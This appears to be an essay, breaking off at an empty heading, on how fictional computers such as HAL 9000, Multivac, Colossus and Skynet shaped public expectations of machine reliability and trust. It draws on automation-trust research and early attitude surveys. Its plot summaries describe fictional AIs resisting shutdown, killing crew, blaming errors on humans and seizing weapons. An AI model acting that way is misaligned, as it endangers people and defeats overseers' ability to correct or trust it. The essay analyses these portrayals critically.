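# How fictional portrayals of computers shaped public expectations of machine reliability

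## Infallible and treacherous computers in fiction, and what calibrated trust is

Stories about computers are about as old as computers, and stories about machines that think or look after a whole society are older. Two stock figures recur in them: the infallible computer, whose answers are always correct, and the treacherous computer, a capable machine that acts against the people it serves. Some stories use one, some use both, and the most famous combines them in a single machine.

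Engineers, journalists and scholars have often suspected that fictional computers affect how people treat real ones, though they disagree about the effect. One view is that fiction taught the public to expect computers that make no mistakes, and so to rely on them too much. Another is that it taught the public to fear computers, and to watch for rebellion rather than ordinary errors such as a wrong address or a bad sum. A more sceptical view is that people use HAL and the Terminator as names for worries they would have had anyway. The dispute concerns reliability, meaning how often a machine does its job correctly, and how closely people's expectations match it. To assess these views, it helps to know what the stories depict and to define fairly exactly what trusting a machine the right amount would mean.

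### The machine that cannot err

The infallible computer appeared in fiction before electronic computers existed. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation, and they come to pray to it as "omnipotent, eternal" even as it breaks down. Isaac Asimov created a mid-century version in Multivac, a vast government computer that appears in more than a dozen of his stories from 1955 onwards. In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac questions one representative citizen and settles every election in the United States from the answers. The story takes the real computer UNIVAC's ability to forecast elections from small samples to its logical end. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), Multivac is credited with a victory until the people who ran it confess to each other that they had not relied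 on it. The chief programmer had doctored the input data, a colleague had doctored the results, and the director, who did not believe the reports, had made decisions by tossing a coin.

In the *Star Trek* episode "Court Martial" (1967), Captain Kirk stands trial because the ship's computer log appears to show that he ejected a crewman's pod too early. Spock, his first officer, then beats the computer at chess several times in a row. Because he had programmed it to play as well as he does, he concludes that someone has tampered with it. In *Mercy* (2026), a detective has ninety minutes to convince an AI judge that he did not kill his wife.

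Few of these writers seem to have believed in the infallible computer. Forster's Machine breaks, Multivac's operators cheat, and the log used as evidence against Kirk is forged. It is mostly the characters who believe the computer is infallible, and the plot follows them as they find out otherwise. Audiences could have remembered either the characters' confidence or its collapse, and we can't learn which by reading the stories more closely.

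### The machine that turns on its users

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", factory-made workers rebel and wipe out the human race. Čapek's robots are made of synthetic flesh and are not computers, but later writers used the same plot for computers. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966, filmed in 1970), the United States gives a defence computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make humanity obey. In *The Terminator* (1984), the defence network Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors.

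*Her* (2013) is much gentler. Its hero falls in love with his computer's operating system, learns that it is in love with hundreds of other people, and loses it when it leaves humanity behind. Nobody dies, but the machine and its owner still end up wanting different things. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) returns to missiles, with a rogue AI taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one after another.

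Treacherous computers in fiction almost never break down. Skynet and Colossus, for example, don't crash or lose data. A treacherous computer that got a tenth of its calculations wrong would not be very dangerous, so it would make a weak villain. The infallible computer and the treacherous one are therefore both brilliant at their tasks, and they differ in whose side they are on. *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer cannot tell a simulated nuclear war from a real one, is one of the few well-known films about a machine that is neither always right nor hostile.

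Asimov nearly combined the infallible computer with the treacherous one in "All the Troubles of the World" (1958). Multivac, which cannot lie, correctly warns the government of a coming crime, and officials discover that Multivac is behind it. The computer is tired and wants to die, and it has been steering a boy towards the lever that would disable it. Ten years later, *2001: A Space Odyssey* combined the two figures more fully, with the crew as the victims.

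### HAL 9000

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, takes place partly aboard Discovery, a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. A computer, HAL 9000, runs nearly everything on the ship, including the sleepers' life support. According to Filmsite's scene-by-scene synopsis, a television interview introduces HAL to the audience. When the interviewer asks whether so much responsibility ever shakes HAL's confidence, HAL replies that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake and that the whole series is "foolproof and incapable of error".

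The crew act as if this were true. During a game of chess, HAL announces that Poole has missed a forced mate and reels off the moves. Poole looks at the board for a moment, agrees and resigns. As Filmsite points out, HAL misnames one of the moves, giving the queen's square as Bishop Three when it should be Bishop Six. That may be a hint of trouble to come or just a slip by the filmmakers, but Poole doesn't challenge it.

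Then HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, a component of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth, still works but will fail completely within seventy-two hours. Bowman goes outside in a pod, swaps the unit for a spare and brings it in for testing, but can find nothing wrong with it. HAL agrees that this is puzzling and suggests putting the old unit back and letting it fail, so that the cause will be easy to track down. But Mission Control compares HAL's results with those of a twin 9000 on Earth, which finds no fault in the unit. HAL appears to have made a mistake. The controllers can hardly believe it and check the finding again.

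When Bowman asks how HAL would account for the disagreement with its twin, HAL replies that it "can only be attributable to human error", as in every earlier case. Poole asks whether there has ever been even the most insignificant computer error in the series, and HAL says there has been none whatsoever. Because HAL attributes every apparent computer failure to a person, no failure can count against the series' perfect record.

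The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to talk where they think HAL cannot hear. Bowman takes some comfort in the fact that HAL proposed refitting the unit, since that would be the surest way to prove HAL wrong. Poole answers that this would count for something only if HAL knew it was wrong. As HAL reads their lips through the window, they agree to go ahead with the test and to disconnect HAL's higher functions if the unit keeps working.

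Poole goes out to refit the unit. HAL takes control of his pod, severs his air line and sends him tumbling into space. While Bowman is out in another pod to retrieve him, HAL turns off the life support of the three hibernating crew members. When Bowman returns with Poole's body, HAL refuses to let him in. Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock without a helmet, climbs into the computer's core and disconnects its memory piece by piece while HAL pleads with him to stop.

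The film leaves open what went wrong. The Turner Classic Movies plot summary treats the fault report as a wrong prediction. Filmsite also raises the possibility that HAL was conspiring against the crew, and Clarke's novel traces the killings to conflicting instructions. If the report was a mistake, HAL turned on the crew when they were about to prove that it could make one. But a deliberately false report would not have been an error, and Bowman and Poole would have been investigating the wrong problem. They responded as engineers would to a malfunction, with a test and a plan to shut HAL down. At the end of their talk, Bowman wonders what HAL would think about being shut down, but neither man acts on the thought.

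### Performance, process and purpose

The difference between a machine that is wrong and one that is against its users has a counterpart in research on automation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed work on trust between people and applied it to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. This attitude does not determine reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

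People who say in a survey that they trust computers may still monitor them closely. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) with people who had filled in a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored as highly complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

In Lee and See's account, trust rests on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far, its predictability and its ability at the task. Process is how the machine does it, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the user. Purpose is why somebody built the machine, and whether people are using it as its designers intended. These parallel ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) had listed as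 bases of trust between people. A patient judges a surgeon in much the same way, by whether she can operate, goes about it properly and has the patient's interest at heart.

In this scheme, the idea of the infallible computer is about performance, and that of the treacherous computer is about purpose. Process gets little attention in either kind of story. Forster writes that his whole world held "not one who understood the monster as a whole", and nobody aboard Discovery examines the reasoning that led HAL to suspect the AE-35 unit. Spock is an exception because he tests the program itself rather than only arguing about its record.

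Purpose applies less directly to HAL. Lee and See have in mind the designers' intent, and operators who trust a machine because they know that intent. An autopilot has no aims beyond its designers', but HAL has its own, and its builders never asked it to kill anybody. The purpose basis also covers the good or bad motives people can attribute to a machine, whether or not it has any.

People also infer one basis for trust from another, taking good results as a sign of sound methods and sound methods as a sign of good intentions. Bowman reasons this way when he takes HAL's willingness to run the test as a sign of integrity, and Poole notices the flaw in the inference. Stories of treacherous computers depend on this flaw, because users can't learn what the machine wants from its excellent record.

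Since the bases are separate, a person can trust the same machine too much in one respect and too little in another. Overtrust is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See treat as an attitude and call distrust, is relying on it less. An accountant might paste a chatbot's figures into a report unchecked because she believes computers do not get sums wrong, yet refuse to let it sort her email because she suspects it has plans of its own. If the chatbot is unreliable with figures but good at sorting email, she is making both mistakes, the first reflecting fiction's infallible computer and the second its treacherous one. If a survey asks her whether she trusts AI, it will be hard to tell whether her answer refers to its accuracy or its intentions.

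### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a machine is at a given task. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus (2019) takes the idea from Muir (1987) and describes it as the state in which people neither misuse nor disuse the system. Both terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who used "misuse" for relying on automation that is inadequate for the task and "disuse" for rejecting automation that is adequate.

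Suppose a tool drafts replies to customers' letters and is right 90% of the time, so it makes 100 errors in 1,000 replies. A user who expects 99% accuracy foresees only 10 errors. A user who expects 60% accuracy foresees 400 and redoes many correct replies.

Suppose it takes 3 minutes to check a reply, 4 minutes to write one from scratch, and an hour to clear up after an error that reaches a customer, and that checking catches every error. Checking all 1,000 replies then takes the least time, with 3,000 minutes of checking and 400 of rewriting the 100 bad ones, or 3,400 in total. Ignoring the tool and writing every reply by hand takes 4,000 minutes, and sending them all unchecked leads to 6,000 minutes of clearing up.

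The users who expect 99% and 60% accuracy both choose sensibly given their expectations, but both lose time. The first expects sending everything unchecked to cause 10 errors and lose 600 minutes, while checking would take 3,040, so she sends everything and loses 6,000 minutes. The second expects checking to take 3,000 minutes, plus 1,600 to rewrite 400 bad replies, so he writes them all by hand. He spends 600 minutes more than he needed to and throws away 900 replies that were right.

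Overtrust is the worse mistake here only because errors take so long to clear up. If each error took 20 minutes, sending everything unchecked would take 2,000 minutes, less than the alternatives, and the user who expected 99% reliability would do better by luck.

Knowing a tool's average accuracy is not enough, either, because accuracy can vary by task. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions and situations. Suppose 800 of the letters are routine and the tool gets 8 of those wrong, while the other 200 are unusual and it gets 92 of those wrong. It is right 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on routine letters and 54% on unusual ones. A user who expects 90% accuracy on every letter undertrusts the tool on the routine ones and badly overtrusts it on the unusual ones. HAL prepares audiences poorly for such a tool because it is advertised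 as equally perfect at chess, conversation and antenna maintenance.

Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows changes in what a machine can do. In Forster's story, trust has almost no resolution. When the music develops gasping sighs and the bath water begins to stink, people complain, then get used to it and keep trusting the Machine. They find it harder to adapt when the beds stop appearing, and they nearly riot. The committee in charge of repairs calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus is "itself in need of repair". By the end the Machine can do almost nothing, yet its users' trust hardly changes for most of its decline.

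Real people have trusted machines both too much and too little. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for a day or more. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both cases can be explained without fiction. A crew can stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time, and mill workers may have had their own reasons to dislike a machine that took over part of their job. Overtrust alone is therefore not evidence that people learned it from films.

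### How a story might change an expectation

Fiction could still matter at the start, before people have much experience to go on. According to Lee and See, a person's initial trust comes from past experience of similar situations, some of it indirect, such as gossip. General expectations matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and matter less as the relationship goes on. A film about a computer might be another form of indirect experience, and would presumably have the most influence on people who had never used a similar machine. This is a guess about how their model would extend to fiction. Lee and See also warn that very little research had examined how individual, organisational and cultural background affects trust in automation.

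Zuboff (1988), a study that Lee and See draw on, found that workers' trust in new technology began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how the technology worked, and only then became a leap of faith. A story, however, can give its audience an opinion about a machine's purpose before they ever use it.

Media researchers have named several ways a story might do this. Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shifts people's beliefs about the real world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner developed it from studies of American television, and the standard example is the heavy viewer who overestimates how common violent crime is. Framing means stressing some aspects of a subject over others, so that the audience thinks about it in those terms. A reporter who compares a billing error to HAL invites readers to think of betrayal rather than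 a typing mistake. Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied.

These effects would work over very different lengths of time, which limits what any one study can detect. An experimenter who shows people a ten-minute clip and then asks them about robots can detect transportation or framing. Cultivation is supposed to take years, so researchers mostly have to look for it by comparing people who watch a lot with people who watch little, and those people differ in many other ways too.

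## The view that fiction taught people to expect error-free computers

If years of exposure to stories can shift beliefs, stories about infallible computers should have affected what people expect of real ones. The argument is that many people expect near-perfection even from computers they have never used, so they can't have learned to expect it from those machines' records. In the 1950s and 1960s, few people outside large organisations had worked with a computer, but anyone could see one at the cinema, so fiction is the likely source of the expectation.

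*The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on the film computers of the period, describes machines that solved impossibly difficult problems from very little information. In the comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), the heroes hijack a naval computer meant for missile trajectories and use it to predict roulette results with improbable accuracy.

Psychological research is also consistent with this view. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people who have neither seen a machine at work nor heard much about it often assume it is perfect. Many early users of ChatGPT, for example, trusted its answers before they learned that it sometimes invents references.

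### What the early surveys asked

Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans about computers in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He found two beliefs, one in the computer as a useful tool and one in the computer as an awesome thinking machine. They were independent, so how strongly someone held one gave little clue about the other. The second belief resembles science fiction, but a thinking machine need not be error-free, since people think and still make mistakes. Lee also did his survey five years before HAL appeared on screen.

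Morrison's Australian follow-up, *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, found a good deal of worry about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could exercise over people's lives. An error-free computer could cause all of these problems, so the worry is weak evidence of how reliable respondents thought computers were.

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine ran a national survey in the United States. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) reported that a majority thought computers were making life better, but that there was major concern in several areas. 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. This finding, too, is about whether people liked what computers were doing, and someone can dislike a machine and still expect it to be right.

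Between February and July 1975, the magazine *Creative Computing* surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany. Ahl reported the results in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*. Two of the survey's 17 statements dealt directly with errors. The percentages below combine "strongly" and "mostly" answers.

| Statement | Adults (300) | Young people (543) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers make mistakes at least 10% of the time | 9.6% agree, 76.7% disagree | 10.3% agree, 60.0% disagree |
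| Programmers and operators make mistakes, but computers are mostly error free | 67.0% agree, 19.3% disagree | 72.3% agree, 13.3% disagree |

These seem to be the best early figures supporting the view that people expected error-free computers. Two-thirds of adults and nearly three-quarters of young people agreed with a statement that HAL could have made. Young people were less sure about the 10% figure, mainly because about 30% of them had no opinion, compared with 14% of adults.

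Still, neither statement is a good test. Someone who thought computers got one answer in twenty wrong would also have rejected the first, without believing that computers are infallible. The second makes two claims at once, so a respondent who felt strongly that programmers make mistakes might have agreed without giving much thought to the other claim.

The sample was also unusual in that about a third of the respondents had training or experience in computing, far more than in the general public. Ahl writes that 36% of the respondents were young people and students, but the table of results gives 64%. The combined percentages in the article fit the table, so the text probably swaps the figures for the two groups.

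*The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a Social Survey Research Centre report to the Canadian government, describes interviews with 1,030 people across Canada in June 1971. When asked whether computers are "extremely accurate and exact", 45% agreed and 45% disagreed.

The researchers called this surprising, because 64% of the sample had had no trouble with errors on computer print-outs sent to their homes. Another 29% had, and 7% weren't sure. Even if everyone in the last two groups doubted the computer's accuracy, they would account for only 36% of the sample, so at least another 9% doubted it without having had such trouble. Three years after *2001*, then, Canadians had no shared belief that computers were infallible, and some doubted them for reasons other than errors on their own bills.

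The same report does contain some support for the view. Only 13% of respondents reported direct contact with a computer, yet 53% thought there was almost no limit to what computers could do. The Social Survey Research Centre concluded that attitudes rested on the computer's "symbolic value" and that people knew little about how the machine worked. In discussion groups and interviews in Montreal, some people saw the computer as a "machine idéale" and thought its information was unbiased. The researchers attributed this to the machine's impersonal image, which lets people forget the unseen programmer. People who rarely encountered a computer must have got such an image secondhand, and films are one possible source.

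### Whose mistake counts

Creative Computing marked the answers to its two statements as right or wrong, not as opinions. Under the word "FACT", it called the first statement "absolutely false" and the second true. By this standard about 68% of the answers were correct, and the magazine was unhappy that the score was not higher. It compared the result with the public's performance on tests of scientific knowledge. So a magazine for computer enthusiasts regarded the belief that computers are mostly error-free as something an educated person ought to have learned.

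Expecting error-free computers was more reasonable than it seems, because hardware and software faults differ. In a hardware fault, the machine fails to do what its design specifies, as when a component burns out and a 1 turns into a 0. In a software fault, the hardware carries out every instruction exactly, but the instructions are wrong.

Suppose a billing program sends a reminder to everyone who made no payment last month, and the programmer forgot to exclude customers who owed nothing. The computer prints those customers a demand for $0.00. Every circuit worked and every subtraction was right, so an engineer would find no faulty part. By the magazine's way of counting, the mistake is the programmer's, not the computer's.

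That is a sensible way to decide who should fix the problem, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether to believe her bill. Reliability, as users experience it, depends on the hardware, the program and the data somebody typed in.

*Consumer difficulties with computerized transactions*, a consumer survey, found that about 40% of individuals or households with average contacts with different types of accounts had at least one error a year. Four-fifths of the errors concerned billing, and people often found them hard to get corrected. The survey also implicated poor software. Many of those customers could still have agreed with the magazine that computers are mostly error free if they blamed people or software rather than the machine. HAL defends the 9000 series' perfect record in the same way, by attributing errors to humans.

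### Two modern scales

Psychologists have since developed questionnaires that come closer to measuring the belief that computers are error-free. One measures the perfect automation schema, which combines the expectation that automation works almost perfectly with low forgiveness when it fails. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues introduced the idea in 2002, and Huber, Lee and colleagues turned it into a scale in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015).

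Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) explains that some statements, such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions," measure high expectations. Others, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken," measure all-or-none thinking, the idea that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all.

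In two studies, Huber and colleagues had people fill in the questionnaire, work with automated aids that sometimes made mistakes, and report how much they trusted the aids. The two parts of the schema, high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, were only weakly related. People who thought in all-or-none terms lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss.

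Later research found the reverse pattern for a different outcome. It included two studies with a human-robot simulator and one with F-16 pilots, who were asked about a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, and all-or-none thinking made no difference. Both findings can be right, because high expectations may be related to how much people trust a machine in general, and all-or-none thinking to how far their trust falls when it fails.

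Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that the scale has had poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to statements intended to measure the same thing did not agree well enough. They wrote a more consistent version, but it was no better at predicting whether people would trust a system or intend to rely on it.

The other scale measures the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that something is accurate and impartial because a machine produced it. In *Machine heuristic* (2024), Yang and Sundar developed the scale through three surveys with 1,129 people in all. They wrote candidate statements based on their own definition of the concept and 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. They then gave the statements to 448 people to see which ones grouped together, and checked the resulting structure on another 411.

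Seven statements remained. The researchers also found six groups of words that people associate with machines, which they labelled expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Expert" and "fair" suit the infallible computer fairly well, but few people would describe HAL as "superfluous".

Something has to trigger this kind of shortcut. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which a sign that something comes from a machine brings to mind a person's existing ideas about machines before they examine it. If those ideas include infallibility, labelling a claim as coming from a computer should make people more likely to believe it.

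In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) tested this with 233 people. Each participant read a tweet making a factual claim. The claim was either accurate or inaccurate, and the tweet came from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants then rated the source's credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy. In the sample as a whole, ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI sources. A difference appeared only among people who scored high on the machine heuristic, and only in an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

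People with high scores also gave more favourable ratings overall, and half the conditions in the experiment used a human journalist. The scale may therefore partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads. With only 233 participants in four conditions, Jung and colleagues could also have missed a small effect of the label.

Larger experiments also don't support the idea that people see computers as infallible. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which had 2,610 participants, a plain notice that a system was an AI changed none of the measured perceptions of it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults and found that an AI label made people think a text was less accurate. Earlier experiments had found either the same drop or no effect.

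A defender of the view can fairly reply that fictional computers do sums and run spaceships rather than write news, and that by 2025 many people had caught a chatbot making things up. These results are evidence about the present and can't show what people believed in 1970.

### Why one error can cost so much trust

If fiction did teach people to expect perfection, they might overtrust computers until the first visible error and undertrust them from then on. Someone who expects a tool to be right 99.9% of the time would put the chance of at least one error in 20 answers at about 2%, so seeing one would shock her. Had she expected 90% accuracy, she would have put that chance at about 88% and found the error unsurprising.

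All-or-none thinking makes trust fall further after an error. People who believe that a working machine never errs take a single error as proof that the machine is broken, however often it worked before. Few people would judge a colleague this way, because they accept that someone good at a job sometimes makes mistakes.

An expectation that computers are error-free would explain why people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) attributes this finding to Dietvorst and colleagues, who called it algorithm aversion. People also often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests this is because they expected it to be flawless and gave its errors too much weight.

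According to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, people notice a machine's mistakes more on tasks they could easily do themselves, and the first failure has a lasting influence on how they deal with the machine. A wrong sum on a restaurant bill may therefore reduce people's trust in a computer more than a wrong weather forecast would, although the forecast is much harder to get right.

The evidence does not fit this account perfectly. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* reports that when people have high expectations, their trust falls more steeply after a machine's failure than after a human error. But Huber and colleagues found that all-or-none thinking predicted the fall in trust, while high expectations did not. Perhaps their scale was too inconsistent to detect an effect of expectations. Or perhaps the fall comes mostly from believing that machines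 are either perfect or broken, and little from believing that they are usually excellent.

The second possibility suggests a better version of the view that fiction is to blame. In *2001*, Bowman and Poole trust HAL completely until one apparently mistaken fault report leads them to plan its disconnection. Audiences may have learned from such scenes that a computer is no longer useful once it makes a mistake, rather than that computers never make mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to measure both what people had watched and how they think about errors. The studies of the two scales related them to trust and judgements of credibility, but not to viewing history.

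The view can also be used to explain both too much trust in computers and too little. Reliance on bad output, which still occurs with AI tools according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, looks like a sign that people expect perfection, and so does the rejection of good output. To be testable, the view has to predict when each will happen. The obvious prediction is that people who expect error-free computers will rely too much on a machine before they see it fail, and too little afterwards.

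### Headlines, salesmen and an election night

Even if the public did expect error-free computers, fiction was not its only source of ideas about them. Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) recorded respondents' age, sex, education, occupation and location, but not what they read or watched. Its results fit equally well whether the public had learned about computers from Asimov or from newspapers.

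In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood explains that Americans kept reading about "mechanical brains" that worked "faster than a human, tirelessly, and without errors". Newspapers thus presented the infallible computer as news. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore describe how the early decades of artificial intelligence, from the 1950s to the early 1970s, produced a powerful myth of the thinking machine, which they trace through popular science magazines, not novels.

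Sellers also made promises. Consultants told executives that computers would outdo people at many business tasks, and salesmen promised rapid gains in office productivity. By the late 1950s, according to Yood, it was clear that these gains had not arrived. The industry did work hard to correct one public belief about computers, that they destroyed jobs.

The most famous advertisement was CBS's election-night broadcast in 1952, which used a UNIVAC, a very large computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the contest between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. In the story people have told for decades, which IEEE-USA InSight calls "a classic cautionary tale", the computer predicted an Eisenhower landslide at about 8:30 p.m., the humans refused to believe it, and hours later they had to admit on air that it had been right.

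Chinoy (2010), in *Battle of the Brains*, examined the recordings and documents and found that the events of election night were more complicated. An early, unaired forecast gave Eisenhower 438 electoral votes to Stevenson's 93, close to the final count of 442 to 89. The odds in Eisenhower's favour were too long for the program to print, so "100 to 1" came out as "00 to 1".

The UNIVAC team had expected a close race, so they had the program disregard much of the trend information. The first forecast to go on air, at about 10:30, gave Eisenhower a comfortable win by 314 to 217. An hour later, when nearly all returns pointed to a heavy Eisenhower victory, UNIVAC's forecast was 24 states each and odds of only 8 to 7. About 15 minutes later, the odds were back at 100 to 1. After midnight the computer still predicted that Stevenson would carry Massachusetts, which he lost. Its operators had been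 entering wrong vote counts for that state all night.

Chinoy also doubts the reported time of the early forecast. It supposedly used about 3.4 million votes, but the count on CBS did not pass 3 million until shortly before 9:15. By then, the public opinion analyst Samuel Lubell had already made a forecast based on telephone calls, telling CBS radio listeners at 8:35 that Eisenhower would "crack the South".

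Charles Collingwood, the CBS reporter assigned to UNIVAC, told viewers that night that 2,000 of its vacuum tubes served only to check 3,500 others and make sure the machine made no mistake. Such checks catch hardware faults, but they could not catch errors in the figures from Massachusetts.

At about 12:30, the Remington Rand executive Arthur Draper came on to explain the strange forecasts. He said the troubles "were all human and not the machine", and summed up, "It was right, we were wrong." Collingwood concluded that "you can't outsmart the machine". Remington Rand had better grounds for blaming human error than HAL did, and it did so on national television sixteen years earlier.

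Many reviewers made fun of UNIVAC, so the broadcast did not simply teach Americans to believe in infallible computers. The television writer of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* described how such gadgets take in a question, flicker their tubes and produce the wrong answer, and *Variety* concluded that a machine would never take the place of a human. An Iowa furniture store owner wrote to the CBS anchorman Walter Cronkite to settle a bet. He remembered that the computer had given odds of 100 to 1, but he and his friends could not agree on which candidate it had favoured.

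People learned this lesson mostly from retellings of the UNIVAC election-night story. The Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024) attributes the familiar version to a publicity campaign by Remington Rand. In Maryland Today's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*, Chinoy complains that a "cartoon-like version" comes back every four years. According to Bochannek (2012), in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*, UNIVAC was perhaps the first computer to become a household name, and newscasters and comedians kept mentioning it for years.

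Isaac Asimov was among those who noticed. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* explains that Asimov modelled Multivac on UNIVAC, and "Franchise" appeared three years after the broadcast. In this case the news influenced the story, so anyone who learned from "Franchise" that computers can call elections was getting a version of Remington Rand's publicity.

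Supporters of the view might answer that journalists borrowed the idea of a mechanical brain from fiction. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* does treat the electronic brains of the screen as successors to the robots of earlier stories, and argues that computers mostly amplified plots that film and television already had. If reporters drew on the same stories, news and fiction were not independent sources, and it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. This is a reasonable objection to crediting newspapers alone, but it also weakens the case for fiction, because if people could have picked up the belief from either source, the fact that they held it is poor evidence that they got it from fiction.

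A more mundane explanation is that people expected computers to calculate correctly because real computers did. Wallace Eckert, who designed a calculator for IBM's headquarters in Manhattan, boasted in the late 1940s that in less than two years it could work out the moon's position at six-hour intervals for the next hundred years. The job would have taken almost 55 years by hand. *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949) uses the word "Accurate!" to introduce a description of a Harvard machine that handled 23-digit numbers.

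A result given to 23 digits is precise, but every digit can be wrong if somebody has entered the wrong figures. People can easily assume that precise arithmetic produces true answers, even without the influence of films. A person who has never caught a calculator in an error has good reason to trust its sums. She goes wrong only when she extends the same trust to an electricity bill, an election forecast or a chatbot's references.

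Films sometimes showed computers getting things wrong. Many of the plots in *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* depend on someone feeding the machine false information. In *Desk Set* (1957), a television network installs a computer to help its research department, and the machine mistakenly sends dismissal notices to the whole department, the head of the network and the engineer who installed it, who isn't on the payroll. Cinema audiences were laughing at this error 18 years before *Creative Computing* told its readers that computers are mostly error free.

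## The view that fiction taught people to fear computers, and for the wrong faults

Many people who write about AI think that audiences took more from machines that do harm on purpose, such as Skynet and Colossus, than from ones like the office computer in *Desk Set*, which fires everyone by mistake. These writers usually claim that stories of rebellion make people distrust machines, including useful ones, and that the stories teach people to fear robot bodies, malice and consciousness and to overlook error, bias, surveillance and the institutions that run the systems.

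The first claim is about how much people fear machines and the second is about which faults they fear, so either could be true without the other. People could fear the wrong faults and still trust computers too much, because fictional villains like Skynet are so competent. A viewer might refuse to have a robot in the house but accept a computer's decision on her loan application, because the scoring program has no body and shows no sign of malice.

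*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) suggests that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but that fiction also lets people examine whether such scenarios are plausible. Heffernan (2023) goes much further in *Orga is not Mecha*. She argues that literal readings of fiction do real damage and that the idea of AI as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, has fictional origins. However, the risk could be real even if the idea came from fiction.

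### Viewing and fear in the United States

The most direct evidence for the first claim comes from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, completed in May 2015 by a random sample of 1,541 adults meant to represent the US population. They rated their fear of four things from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid): robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing people at work, artificial intelligence, and people trusting artificial intelligence to do work. About 26% fell into groups that were afraid or very afraid, while 44% were barely afraid or not afraid at all.

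The survey also found that people who watched science fiction more often were more afraid, even after allowing for sex, age, education, income and employment. The relationship was statistically significant but very small, with a correlation of 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A person whose viewing was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.05 points higher on the four-point scale of fear. The gap between people who had finished only high school and people with a degree was 0.31 points, about six times as large.

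Among Americans in 2015, other fears predicted fear of robots and AI much better than viewing habits did. Fear of robots and AI correlated at 0.25 with fear of loneliness and at 0.36 with fear of drones.

A better measure of viewing might have shown a stronger relationship. The survey's single question about viewing covered films and television about "science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires, and zombies", so someone who watched many vampire dramas counted as a heavy viewer even if they had never seen a fictional computer. But even a strong correlation in one survey would not show whether viewing causes fear.

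The four ratings are also relevant to the second claim. Fear of people trusting AI to do work is close to a fear of overtrust, and fear of robots replacing workers is about employers as much as machines. If films had taught people to fear rebellion in particular, fear of robots that make their own decisions should have been less closely related to the other three fears. But the four ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into a single score. That may partly be because people tend to give similar ratings to similar items when they rate several in a row.

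The share of Americans who count as fearful depends on the threshold a researcher uses. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017) describes an analysis that classed more than a third of the same survey's respondents as "technophobes". They were much more likely than others to fear losing their jobs to technology and to suffer from anxiety.

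### Eight stories about AI

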